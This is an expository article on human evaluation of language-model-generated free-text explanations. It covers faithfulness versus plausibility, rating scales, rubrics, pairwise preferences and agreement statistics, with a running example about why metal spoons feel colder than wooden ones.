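# Human evaluation of model-generated explanations, compared with automatic metrics

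## What is being judged when people judge an explanation?

A free-text explanation is an explanation in ordinary sentences. Language models write them to explain why an answer is right, why a phenomenon occurs, or why a piece of code fails. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a review of 65 datasets of explanations, distinguishes free text from highlights, which pick out words of the input, and from structured explanations, which follow a fixed form such as a chain of facts. In one of its examples, a dog with a number on its back runs on "the track", and the task is to say whether this contradicts the statement that the dog runs around his yard. A highlight can only mark words in these two sentences, while the free-text explanation adds the fact that race tracks are not usually in people's yards, which neither sentence contains.

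Free-text explanations are easy to read but hard to evaluate. Researchers can count the words that a model and a person both highlighted, but two good free-text explanations may share hardly any words, so somebody has to read them. Human evaluation is slow and costs money, so researchers also use automatic scores, hoping that these agree with human judgments.

A metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one in the same room. A person might explain this by writing, "Metal conducts heat away from the hand faster than wood does." When researchers compare generated explanations with a text like this, they call it a reference explanation. A model might produce the following three candidates.

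| Candidate | Text | Words also in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | "Wood insulates, so skin touching it loses little warmth" | 1 of 9 |
| Wrong | "Metal conducts heat away from the hand slower than wood does" | 10 of 11 |
| Circular | "Metal feels colder than wood does" | 4 of 6 |

The valid candidate explains the same physics in terms of the wood. The wrong one changes a single word, which reverses the physics. The circular one is true but only restates the question.

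### Four qualities

Plausibility is how convincing and sensible an explanation seems to a reader, so a wrong explanation can be plausible. The wrong candidate reads like a physics explanation, and a reader who skims, or who has no firm idea of what conduction does to a hand, may well accept it, though a physicist will not. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) makes the same point about explanations of a model's predictions, which can be convincing whether or not the prediction was correct.

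Informativeness is how much an explanation tells the reader beyond what the question and answer already say. The circular candidate adds nothing, though a reader who only wants to know whether it makes sense would probably accept it. The wrong candidate is fairly informative because it makes a definite, though false, claim about heat, and informativeness in this sense does not require truth.

Explanatory adequacy is whether an explanation gives the reasons that answer the why-question, correctly and completely enough for its reader. The term comes from science teaching and means giving an understanding of how or why something happens. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) uses it in a marking scheme for explanations, modelled on those that teachers use. Of the three candidates, only the valid one is adequate, and even it may need another sentence for a reader who has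 never heard that "cold" is what heat leaving the skin feels like.

An adequate explanation can still be unconvincing or uninformative. A reader who is sure that the metal spoon is actually colder, and doesn't just feel colder, may find the reference explanation irrelevant. If a quiz answer already reads "the metal one, because it conducts heat away faster", the reference explanation adds nothing to it.

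Faithfulness is whether an explanation of a model's answer reflects how the model reached it. A model might answer "metal" only because "metal" and "cold" appear together in its training text, and then print the reference sentence. That explanation would be plausible, informative and adequate, but unfaithful. If another model had stored the fact that metal feels colder and simply retrieved it, the circular candidate would be the faithful one. The wrong candidate could also be faithful, if the model that printed it had stored the physics backwards.

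### Why readers cannot see faithfulness

An annotator (a person who judges explanations for a study) can assess the first three qualities with the text, the question and some knowledge of the subject. Faithfulness can't be judged from the text alone, because it depends on how the system reached its answer. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this with an explanation that is both plausible and faithful to system A. If the same text is paired with system B, which reaches the same answer by another route, the explanation is just as plausible but no longer faithful.

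Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement at all. People who understood the model well enough to check an explanation would not need one. When asked whether an explanation is faithful, people report how plausible they find it.

Measuring whether users make better decisions with the explanations doesn't show whether the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the system relied on. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome for a judge who reads a prediction that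 a defendant will reoffend and takes the explanation for the system's real reasoning.

To measure faithfulness, researchers have to interfere with the model or its input. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which of them change the answer. The results correlated positively with plausibility scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o on two datasets, though the sample was small. Larger models tended to do better on both measures, but this reflects differences in model quality and doesn't justify using a plausibility score to judge faithfulness.

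Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, call models' explanations of their own answers "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and they also doubt many of the existing tests of faithfulness. A common test is to delete the words that the explanation cites and check whether the answer changes. But a language model may give the same answer from stored knowledge, or change its answer because a comma is missing.

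### Explaining the world and explaining the model

"Why does metal feel colder?" is a question about heat and touch, while "Why did you answer 'metal'?" is about how a model reached its answer. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review drawing on more than 250 social science publications, distinguishes a justification, which explains why a decision is good, from an account of how the decision was made. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes the researcher Camburu, who similarly warns that sound arguments for the right answer do not depend on how any model made its decision.

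The difference between explaining why an answer is true and explaining why the model gave it is clearest when the answer is wrong. Suppose the model answers that the wooden object feels colder than the metal one in that room. Nobody can explain why that is true, because it is false. But something still caused the model to give that answer, and a faithful explanation would report that cause, however bad it looked.

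The datasets blur the difference between explaining why a label is correct and explaining why a model chose it. According to Wiegreffe and Marasović, explanations in this field answer the question "why is [input] assigned [label]?", which can be read either way. But the people who wrote the human explanations were justifying the correct label, and could not have been describing how a neural network works. So comparing a model's explanations with these references tests how well the model explains the world, as does nearly everything an annotator can judge by reading. The comparison reveals little about why the model answered as it did.

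### What people look for

Philosophers and psychologists worked on good explanations long before language models wrote any. Miller takes an explanation to be an answer to a why-question, and his main finding is that people seldom want all the causes. They want to know why this happened rather than that. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, holds that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than", and that whatever the two cases share drops into the background. Both spoons lie in the same room and meet the same hand, so neither fact explains anything. Conduction differs, so conduction explains. Change the contrast and the same sentence fails: if the metal spoon feels colder today than yesterday, its conductivity is no answer, since it was the same yesterday. (Not everyone accepts that all why-questions work this way. Miller cites Van Bouwel and Weber, who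 think that people also ask plain ones, out of curiosity.)

An explanation can be true and still be a poor one. Miller retells a standard example, the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Faulty seals are a better explanation than oxygen in the atmosphere, even though the oxygen was certainly present and the seals were only the likely cause, because everyone already assumes the oxygen. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, Hilton says an explanation should be probably true, informative, relevant and clear.

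How good an explanation is depends partly on the listener. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, imagine Bob asking Alice why she is so tanned. "I was just in Rome!" is a good answer unless Bob knows that it rained in Rome all week, or already knew that she had been there. An annotator who rates an explanation without knowing whom it is for has to guess what that person knows.

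People also prefer simple explanations. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, told students about an alien with two symptoms, which either one disease or a pair of diseases could account for. With no information on how common the diseases were, 96 percent chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation, and many of them reasonably said it was also the more likely one. But the preference persisted in further experiments where students learned how common each disease was. Lombrozo reports in *Explanatory Preferences Shape Learning and Inference* (2016) that the two-disease explanation had to be ten times as likely before a majority chose it. People followed the odds only when the experimenter told them the probability of each explanation outright. The preference also depends on how the causes and effects are arranged. In *Causal Structure and Probability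 Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, a study of 544 adults, it was strong when one cause competed with two to explain two separate effects, weak when the two causes jointly produced a single effect, and reversed under another arrangement of causes.

Coherence with what the reader already believes counts as well, which is bad news for correct explanations of surprising facts.

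Explanatory vices, Lombrozo's term for features that make an explanation seem better than it is, are a more serious worry for anyone who collects human judgements. In one set of experiments, people without expertise became worse at telling good explanations of psychological findings from bad ones when the text included some mostly irrelevant neuroscience. Length alone also made explanations seem better. The circular explanation could benefit in the same way, since "Thermoreceptors in the skin register metal as colder than wood" only restates the question in technical terms. Most of these experiments used short, invented cases, so the effects may differ in size for a page of model output, but people probably bring the same habits of judgement to it.

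### Collecting judgements and comparing them

Researchers collect annotators' judgements in three ways. One is rating, where an annotator judges a single explanation on a scale or by yes or no. An annotator might score the circular candidate from 1 to 5 for informativeness, or answer a list of yes-or-no questions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues use such a list, including whether the text gives a reason and whether it is coherent.

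To give a pairwise preference, an annotator chooses the better of two explanations of the same thing, with or without the option of a tie. The choice is easy when one explanation is valid and the other is circular, but harder when one is circular and the other is wrong, because the annotator must decide whether an uninformative explanation is worse than a false one.

Error analysis means locating and classifying an explanation's faults. Here the annotator would mark the word "slower" and label it a factual error. The practice is well established in machine translation, where the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework sorts errors into seven broad types and narrower subtypes.

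The automatic scores come from similarity metrics or model judges. A similarity metric, such as BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore, measures how closely a text resembles a reference explanation. A model judge is a language model that researchers prompt to rate or compare explanations in place of a person, such as GPT-4o in the activation-patching study.

Researchers who compare judgements often use an agreement coefficient, such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, to measure how far annotators agree beyond chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The correction is needed because raw agreement can be high by chance alone. Two annotators who each approve nine explanations in ten at random, without reading any, will still agree 82 percent of the time. A high coefficient does not mean the annotators are right, since both can miss the same error.

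A rank correlation shows how similarly two measures order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when one is the reverse of the other. Suppose people rank the valid candidate first, the circular one second and the wrong one last. Ranking the same three by the share of their words that also occur in the reference, as in the table above, reverses that order, so the rank correlation is -1. These three sentences were chosen as an illustration and aren't evidence about real metrics, but Schuff and colleagues did find poor correlations between automatic scores and human ratings when they tested ten question-answering systems. Those systems explained their answers by selecting facts from Wikipedia, which is easier to score than free text.

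## What can ratings show, and how should the questions be put?

Researchers who want human judgements of a text usually ask for ratings. Howcroft, Belz and colleagues (2020), in *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation*, found 478 evaluations in 165 papers from the specialist conferences on text generation between 2000 and 2019. People scored texts one at a time in 207 of these, rated their agreement with a statement about the text in another 48, and compared texts in only 72.

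A rating gives each explanation its own score, so a researcher can average a system's scores or add a new system later without repeating the old work. But the annotator may have answered a different question from the one the researcher had in mind.

### One score or several

The simplest design is to ask raters one yes-or-no question. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *WT5?!*, trained a language model to write an explanation after each answer, then asked crowdworkers whether the explanation supported the answer. They kept the question simple because many of the workers were not language experts. Five workers judged each explanation, and the majority decided. On e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, 90 percent of the model's explanations passed, compared with 78 percent of the dataset's human-written ones. On CoS-E, a set of commonsense questions, the figures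 were 30 and 16 percent.

Asking raters one yes-or-no question was enough to show that most of the human explanations in CoS-E were bad. Reading them confirms this. For a question about what you fill with ink to print, with the answer "printer", the human explanation is "health complications". The yes-or-no ratings could not show what was wrong with the 70 percent of model explanations that failed.

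Star ratings have the same weakness. In *COPA-SSE*, Brassard, Heinzerling and colleagues (2022) collected 9,747 short explanations of everyday causes and effects, such as why a team lost a game. Workers built them from small statements, each with a fixed relation such as "causes" in the middle, so they are stiffer than ordinary free text. Five other workers rated each explanation with up to five stars. One low-rated explanation of why somebody went for a walk when the rain subsided was "The rain has a fresh smell." The ratings don't show whether workers marked it down because it was irrelevant, because it was thin, or because it explained nothing. Brassard and colleagues advise against using the stars to measure any single characteristic, such as relevance or thoroughness, because they didn't define the stars that way.

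Defining the overall score more precisely doesn't help if the definition leaves out correctness. The instructions in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) define "quality" as how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seems. That may be adequate for generated text in general, but it could allow full marks for the false explanation that metal conducts heat away from the hand more slowly than wood.

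The obvious remedy is to ask about several qualities separately. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists the qualities researchers now commonly ask about: fluency, clarity, coherence, informativeness, factual correctness, redundancy and helpfulness. Separate scores for informativeness and correctness would distinguish the circular candidate from the wrong one, whereas both might get 3 out of 5 on a single overall scale.

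Each added criterion means more work for the annotator, and Sun notes that cost already often limits human evaluation to a small sample of explanations. The scores also aren't independent, because an annotator who likes an explanation tends to rate it higher on every criterion. And if the researcher wants to know which system is better, someone still has to decide how much a point of correctness is worth in points of informativeness. An overall question is therefore probably worth keeping alongside the specific ones, because it records how annotators themselves weigh the criteria.

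### What a criterion name leaves open

Splitting quality into criteria only helps if people know what the criteria mean. The 478 evaluations that Howcroft and colleagues examined used 204 different names for about 71 distinct qualities, and sometimes the same name, such as "readability", covered different qualities in different papers. The papers gave no definition for 279 of the evaluations, and for 311 they didn't print the question that the evaluators saw.

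The reviewers had trouble working out what had been measured. When nine of them independently coded the same ten papers, their agreement coefficient for the quality being assessed was 0.12, and even the five who agreed best with the rest reached only 0.25. Some of the disagreement arose because some reviewers matched one name in a paper to several qualities. But the reviewers were specialists with written guidelines, so a casual reader is unlikely to do better.

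Papers define "coherence", for example, in different ways. For Galvan-Sosa and colleagues, an explanation is coherent if its ideas follow from one another and it makes sense as a whole. In *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text*, a coherent text keeps to one thread and doesn't read like a series of disconnected sentences. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) told annotators that a coherent explanation is sensible and clear and "effectively captures the rationale". *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (2024) lists several more published definitions, one of which includes whether the sentences flow together "logically and aesthetically".

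The circular candidate, "Metal feels colder than wood does", should score well on coherence under the second definition, because it is only one sentence long and cannot wander off topic. It should score badly under the definition from Wang and colleagues, because it contains no rationale. Two papers could therefore correctly report opposite coherence scores for the same sentence.

"Clarity" is also used inconsistently. Wang and colleagues treat it as part of coherence, while in research on student essays it generally means how clearly the writer states a thesis. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues considered it for their rubric but dropped it as too vague.

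The exact wording matters just as much for informativeness. Suppose annotators see the spoon question, the answer and the circular candidate, and have to give a score from 1 to 5. Here are two questions that a researcher might put to them:

- "How much relevant information does the explanation contain?"
- "How much does the explanation tell you that the question and answer do not?"

The candidate could get a 3 or a 4 under the first wording, since metal, wood and coldness are all relevant, but it should get a 1 under the second. A third wording, "How much did you learn?", would make the rating depend on the annotator's own knowledge, so a physicist would have to give the valid candidate a 1 as well. The second wording fits the sense of informativeness needed here, and an annotator can check the answer against the page.

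*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, warns that vague criteria can lower both agreement between evaluators and the chance of reproducing a result, but that a well-specified evaluation costs more. Writing and testing good definitions takes time, but printing the question in the paper takes almost no effort and would have spared Howcroft and colleagues a good deal of guesswork.

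### Yes or no, stars and numbered scales

Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, and annotators don't need to agree on what a rating of 3 means. But a barely acceptable explanation and an excellent one both get a yes. Having several annotators recovers some of the difference, because five yeses suggest a better explanation than three. A majority vote like the one in *WT5?!* discards this information.

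Scales with five or seven points record degrees. A common one is the Likert scale, on which annotators rate how far they agree with a statement. Wang and colleagues used a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree") to test whether quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, worsens the model's explanations. Their 48 participants rated explanations from the quantized models up to 8.5 percent lower for trustworthiness and coherence. The agreement coefficient for free-text explanations was 0.71, so the scale detected a fairly modest difference.

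The statements themselves are weaker. The coherence item combines several questions, so someone who finds an explanation clear but thinks it misses the rationale has no good answer. The trustworthiness item is about whether people can rely on the explanation, which a reader who has only the text mostly can't know. They can say whether it looks reliable, but that is the same as rating its plausibility.

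A longer scale is more precise only if annotators can tell its points apart. *Evaluate What You Can't Evaluate* (2023) uses a ten-level fluency scale with a description for each level. Text at level 7 has "only a few minor errors", while text at level 8, which is supposed to be better, has "some minor errors", so annotators have almost no basis for choosing between the two. Going from five points to seven makes sense if annotators in a trial run mostly use one or two points and want an option in between. Otherwise, it probably adds noise.

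Descriptions of this kind are called anchors. Without them, one annotator's three stars may be another's four, and a strict annotator who happens to see mostly system A will make system A look bad. Anchors work when each one describes something visible in the text. For informativeness, a three-point scale could run as follows:

| Score | Anchor | Example for the spoons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Only restates the question or answer | "Metal feels colder than wood does" |
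| 2 | Adds a relevant fact but doesn't connect it to the answer | "Metal is a conductor" |
| 3 | Adds a fact and connects it to the answer | "Wood insulates, so skin touching it loses little warmth" |

Anchors have to fit the explanations people will actually see. These would be useless for page-long explanations that nearly all contain some connected fact.

On any scale, an average can hide an important disagreement between raters. If three people who skim an incorrect explanation give it 5 for overall quality, and two who know some physics give it 1, the mean is 3.4. A dull but correct explanation rated 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 has the same mean. Researchers should publish the individual ratings, or at least how many there were at each point on the scale, so that readers can tell such cases apart.

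### Instructions and control items

Rating instructions sometimes lead annotators to reward the wrong qualities. Brassard and colleagues define a good explanation as a *minimal* set of relevant statements connecting question and answer, yet they told their workers to give higher ratings to relevant and *more detailed* statements. People already tend to find longer explanations better, and this instruction reinforces that tendency. Even so, the workers gave low ratings to detailed, related statements that failed to explain why the answer was correct.

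Good instructions also list what evaluators should ignore. The evaluators in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* had to disregard stray formatting characters and treat simple English as equal to complex English, which keeps irrelevant differences out of the ratings. Instructions for rating explanations should also name the intended reader.

Control items catch people who aren't reading. In COPA-SSE, each worker rated five explanations and then rated the first one again. If the two ratings differed by more than one star, Brassard and colleagues disregarded that worker's ratings. If they differed by exactly one star, they kept the later rating, because seeing the other explanations could reasonably change someone's mind.

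This is a loose filter. A worker who clicks stars at random will land within one star of their first rating 52 percent of the time, and one who gives everything four stars will always pass. Narang and colleagues instead put a question with a known answer into every batch of ten and collected new ratings for any batch where the worker got it wrong. That catches a worker who always says yes, provided the right answer is no, but a random guesser still passes half the time. Several such items per annotator are much harder to pass by luck, and it also helps if they resemble the mistakes that matter. The circular spoon explanation tests whether annotators understood the question about informativeness, while an obviously nonsensical explanation only tests whether they are paying attention.

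### A rubric in full: Rubrik's CUBE

A rubric is a list of criteria with examples of what passes and what fails. The rubric in *Rubrik's Cube*, called Rubrik, replaces scales with a sequence of yes-or-no decisions. It sorts explanations into three types, each with components (the parts an explanation must contain) and dimensions (the qualities that make it good). Each type also includes all the requirements of the one before it.

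| Type | Added components | Added dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Commentary | The choice made, and a reason for it | Grammaticality, word choice, cohesion (linking words), conciseness, appropriateness, coherence |
| Justification | Evidence | Plausibility of the evidence |
| Argument | Emotional appeals, or qualifiers such as hedges | Clarity of the writer's stance |

An evaluator first specifies the task, the audience and the purpose of the explanation, then works down the table. If the choice or the reason is missing, the type is "None" and the evaluation ends. If both are present but the explanation fails on any of the six dimensions, it is rated a bad Commentary and the evaluation also ends. An explanation moves on to the next type only if it passes on all six.

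Galvan-Sosa and colleagues built the rubric for multiple-choice answers, so the wrong candidate has to be adapted slightly before the rubric can be applied to it. Here the question is which spoon feels colder, metal or wood, and the reader is an adult with no training in physics. Neither the wrong candidate nor the valid one states a choice, so both would count as "None". The models in the study had to begin with "The right answer is", so the wrong candidate gets the same opening: "The right answer is metal, because metal conducts heat away from the hand slower than wood does."

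1. The explanation states a choice and gives a reason, so it is at least a Commentary.
2. Grammar, word choice, linking words and appropriateness are fine, and no part of it is redundant. Coherence depends on the evaluator. Someone who knows that losing heat is what makes a hand feel cold will notice that slower conduction points to the wrong spoon. They answer no, and the result is a bad Commentary. Someone who doesn't notice carries on.
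3. The claim about conduction counts as evidence from general knowledge, so the explanation is now at least a Justification.
4. An evaluator who saw nothing wrong at step 2 will probably find the evidence plausible too, which makes it a good Justification.
5. There are no emotional appeals or hedges, so the evaluation stops.

The same false sentence is therefore a bad Commentary or a good Justification, depending on the reader. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues say that they did not design the rubric to test truth, but a reader who sees only the label "good" may not realise this. The circular candidate rightly does worse. It fails either because it gives no reason or because it repeats the question.

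CUBE, the dataset that goes with the rubric, contains 26,420 explanations of answers in four tasks: picking the most likely continuation of a situation, naming a logical fallacy, reading comprehension and grading learners' essays. Six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote 24,000 of them, and seven people wrote the rest. Only 5,060 were evaluated with the rubric. Two human experts and GPT-4o judged 920 of these, about 3 percent of the dataset, and GPT-4o alone judged the other 4,140.

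The two experts agreed at 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.878 on the detailed decisions, using a measure that the team designed to give partial credit. The 0.86 is therefore weak evidence that two people using the rubric will sort explanations in the same way. If one evaluator chooses Commentary and the other chooses Justification, that counts as 67 percent agreement on the type. One expert found 221 Arguments among the 920 explanations and the other found 422. The model Command R+ gave 894 of the 920 the same type, Justification, and its agreement score for type was still 0.831. Because of this, the team added a second measure that penalises such lopsided labelling. Command R+ came last on it and GPT-4o came first, so the team made GPT-4o the third evaluator.

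Few explanations were bad, and most of the bad ones were Commentaries. The models' bad Commentaries nearly always failed on conciseness, about 97 percent of the time for the open models and 99 percent for the closed ones. Bad human explanations mostly lacked coherence, although those written by language-assessment professionals failed mainly on grammar.

"Not concise" sounds like a complaint about style, but here it covers more than that. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues count a sentence as redundant if it repeats what the question already says. Their example of a failure is an explanation that picks the option about a woman using a lawnmower and then cutting the grass, because she uses a lawnmower and then cuts the grass. Most people would call that circular. The rubric has no dimension for informativeness, so circular explanations end up under conciseness together with merely wordy ones, and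 the 97 and 99 percent figures cannot show how many there were of each. (The models had explicit instructions not to just paraphrase the question, so at least some of them were ignoring their instructions.)

The order of the decisions is also a drawback, because one superfluous sentence turns a correct, well-supported explanation into a bad Commentary, and its evidence never counts towards the label. Anyone who cares more about evidence than length would do better to report the individual yes-or-no decisions instead of the final label. Those decisions are the best part of the rubric because, unlike stars, they show what went wrong.

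### When nearly every explanation passes

A ceiling effect occurs when most items score at or near the top of a scale, which hides real differences between them. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) provide a clear example in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*. They trained two small Llama models to give explanations that depend on the same words of the question as the model's answer does. To check that the training hadn't made the explanations worse for readers, three graduate students rated the plausibility of 80 explanations from 1 to 3. The mean was 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

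Half of the 80 explanations came from each version, which makes 120 ratings per version. The original models' explanations fell about 10 points short of a possible 240, and the trained models' fell about 14 short. That difference amounts to roughly five ratings of 2 instead of 3, so the ratings can't establish whether the training did slight harm or none. They do rule out severe damage, such as the training having turned the explanations into gibberish. Admoni and colleagues claim little more than this. They call the study a sanity check and leave open whether the new explanations are more helpful.

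The instructions probably raised the scores, because the students had to disregard alternative answers, outside knowledge and the model's internal reasoning. An annotator who is not allowed to use outside knowledge can hardly object to the false claim that metal conducts heat more slowly than wood, so the incorrect explanation about the spoon might well have scored 3.

Ceiling effects also become more common as models improve. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025. In dialogue research, far fewer human evaluations measured fluency and informativeness by the end of the period, probably because modern models do well on both. Dropping a question on which every system scores well is sensible, as long as a harder one replaces it.

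Researchers can usually detect a ceiling effect early by running a trial with twenty or thirty explanations. If nearly all of them get the top score, there is still time to change the question. An easy question such as "Is this plausible?" can be replaced with a harder one that is closer to explanatory adequacy, such as "Could a reader use this to work out why a metal bench feels colder than a wooden one?" If researchers add points to the scale, the new anchors should distinguish acceptable explanations from very good ones, since extra points at the bottom don't help when all the explanations score at the top.

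Mixing in explanations with known faults, such as circular or wrong ones, also helps. If annotators give these 3 out of 3 along with everything else, the scale isn't separating good explanations from bad ones, and the real systems' high scores mean very little. Choosing harder questions, on which models make more mistakes, also spreads the scores out. The average then describes performance on hard questions only, and the paper has to state this.

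Reporting the share of explanations below the top score is more honest than reporting a mean of 2.92 out of 3, although it can't recover differences that the annotators had no way to express. Uniformly high ratings also make agreement coefficients hard to interpret. If two systems both score close to 3, it is better to show annotators an explanation from each and ask which is better, because an annotator who gave both the top score may still have a clear preference.

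## What do pairwise preferences add, and what do they hide?

A pairwise preference gives the order of two explanations, but it doesn't show whether either of them is any good.

### Setting up a comparison

The annotator sees a question, its answer and two explanations. Both explanations have to address the same question, or annotators will end up comparing the questions. The researcher hides where each explanation came from, because people who know that a language model wrote one of them may judge the model instead of the text. The researcher also randomises the order of the explanations, in case annotators favour whichever they read first.

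Researchers also have to decide whether to allow ties. If they don't, annotators who see no difference have to guess, which adds noise. But allowing ties lets annotators avoid the hard cases, and the result then depends on how the researcher counts the ties. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised Explanation Generation via Correct Instantiations*, tested a method for explaining why a statement is false, such as "John put an elephant into the fridge". The model first writes true variants, with a turkey or a peach in the fridge, and then explains how the false statement differs from them. Three annotators compared 100 of these explanations with ones the model wrote without the variants. On everyday statements like this one, they preferred the new method 37 percent of the time and the old one 20 percent, and called the rest ties. The new method therefore won 37 percent of all comparisons,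 or 65 percent excluding ties. A paper should report the shares of wins, losses and ties so that readers can calculate either figure.

A tie can mean that both explanations are good or that both are useless. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) gave annotators separate buttons for "both equally good" and "both equally bad". But they merged the two into one column in their results tables, which loses the only information the comparisons contained about absolute quality.

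### Why choosing is easier than scoring

A strict annotator and a lenient one will give the same explanation different ratings, but they can easily make the same choice between two.

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both methods on seven tasks, with 100 crowdworkers on each. Some workers entered a number for every item, such as the distance between two cities, while others saw the items in pairs and picked the larger. The researchers converted the numbers into choices to see how often each group got the order wrong. For distances, the workers who entered numbers were wrong 46 percent of the time, and those who chose directly were wrong 17 percent of the time. Choosing was more accurate and faster on all seven tasks, which suggests that people don't compare two things by scoring each one and subtracting.

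The task most like judging explanations was evaluating advertising taglines for originality, clarity and relevance. Taglines have no correct order, so the error figures for this task measure how often workers disagreed with one another. Choosing had almost no advantage here, with 29 percent disagreement against 31 percent for rating, but it was still faster, with a median time of 251 seconds against 342.

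However, each choice carries very little information. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, notes that a poor method may beat a very poor one by a wide margin. Raters would almost always choose the circular explanation of the spoons, "Metal feels colder than wood does", over "Spoons are for eating soup".

The number of pairs to compare also grows quickly, from six with four systems to 190 with twenty. In *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, Goldberger and Rudi (2026) therefore recommend starting mostly with cheap thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and shifting to comparisons among the items that do well. They have tested this only in simulations, but the reasoning is sound for finding the best few explanations, since ranking the poor ones against each other wastes effort.

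### GPT-3 against human-written explanations

The best-known comparison of this kind, by Wiegreffe and colleagues, used a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 from the summer of 2021. The model is now outdated, but the comparison clearly shows what researchers can and cannot learn from preferences.

GPT-3 saw between 8 and 24 examples, each with a question, the correct answer and an explanation, and then wrote an explanation for a new question and its correct answer. Three workers compared each of these explanations with one that a person had written for the same question. They did this for 250 questions from each of three datasets, CoS-E, ECQA and e-SNLI. CoS-E and ECQA both explain answers to multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. Many of the human explanations in CoS-E had already failed a simple yes-or-no test. ECQA is a later replacement, whose writers also had to say why the other options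 were wrong. e-SNLI uses sentence pairs from a task called natural language inference (NLI).

In the first round, the examples in the prompt came from the datasets. The researchers then wrote 115 better explanations and repeated the comparison using those as examples.

| Human explanations | Examples given to GPT-3 | Human preferred | Tie | GPT-3 preferred | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
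| CoS-E | From the dataset | 20.3% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 0.5 |
| CoS-E | By the researchers | 7.2% | 13.9% | 78.9% | 0.5 |
| ECQA | From the dataset | 52.7% | 12.9% | 34.4% | 0.2 |
| ECQA | By the researchers | 44.5% | 9.7% | 45.7% | 0.4 |
| e-SNLI | From the dataset | 63.6% | 11.6% | 24.8% | 0.3 |
| e-SNLI | By the researchers | 49.6% | 9.7% | 40.7% | 0.2 |

When GPT-3 was prompted with the datasets' own examples, workers preferred its explanations to the dataset's only on CoS-E, where the dataset's explanations were weak. With better examples in the prompt, they preferred GPT-3's explanations about as often as the dataset's on ECQA, and the gap on e-SNLI became much smaller. When workers compared GPT-3's two sets of explanations directly, they preferred those from the better prompts by 80 percent to 7 on CoS-E, 75 to 16 on ECQA and 42 to 31 on e-SNLI. A finding that people prefer a model's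 explanations therefore partly reflects how well the prompt was written.

The design also put ECQA at a disadvantage. Workers saw the correct answer but not the other options, and had to treat the answer as correct even if they disagreed with it. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose this setup because they had found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disputed the answer. But workers then read ECQA's remarks about the wrong options without knowing what those options were, which the researchers concede may have biased the judgements slightly.

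In the last round, GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each question, and a smaller model trained on people's yes-or-no judgements picked one. Workers now preferred GPT-3's explanations to ECQA's by 70 percent to 20, but their agreement coefficient was only 0.05, which is close to chance. A clear overall preference and low agreement can easily occur together if every worker picks GPT-3 seven times in ten, but on different questions. In that case, nobody can say which of GPT-3's explanations were the better ones.

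### Preferred, but often not good enough

Wiegreffe and colleagues suspected that workers might be choosing explanations for superficial reasons, so they also had people rate the explanations one at a time on seven criteria. Workers first saw only the explanation and said whether it was factual and grammatical. If they needed more information to judge the facts, the explanation counted as not general enough. They then saw the question and answer, and said whether the explanation gave any new facts or reasoning, whether these supported the answer, and whether there was enough of them. In a separate run, workers said whether the explanation was acceptable overall.

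GPT-3 did well on the first three criteria, with almost perfect grammar, but less well on the others. On a scale from -1 (everyone said no) to 1 (everyone said yes), its explanations averaged 0.1 for new information on both tasks, compared with 0.6 for the human explanations in ECQA and 0.2 for those in e-SNLI. They also supported the answer less well than the human explanations did. All three workers accepted only 46.3 percent of GPT-3's explanations for CommonsenseQA and 31.5 percent for NLI. At least two of the three accepted 77.9 and 51.0 percent, respectively.

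The score for new information is less reliable than it looks. Workers judged whether the explanation provided anything "not stated in the question and answer", which is about as checkable as such a question gets. Yet their agreement on GPT-3's explanations was 0.09 for CommonsenseQA and -0.01 for NLI, roughly what random answers would give. The average may still reflect a real difference between sources, but the ratings are too unreliable to show whether a particular explanation was informative.

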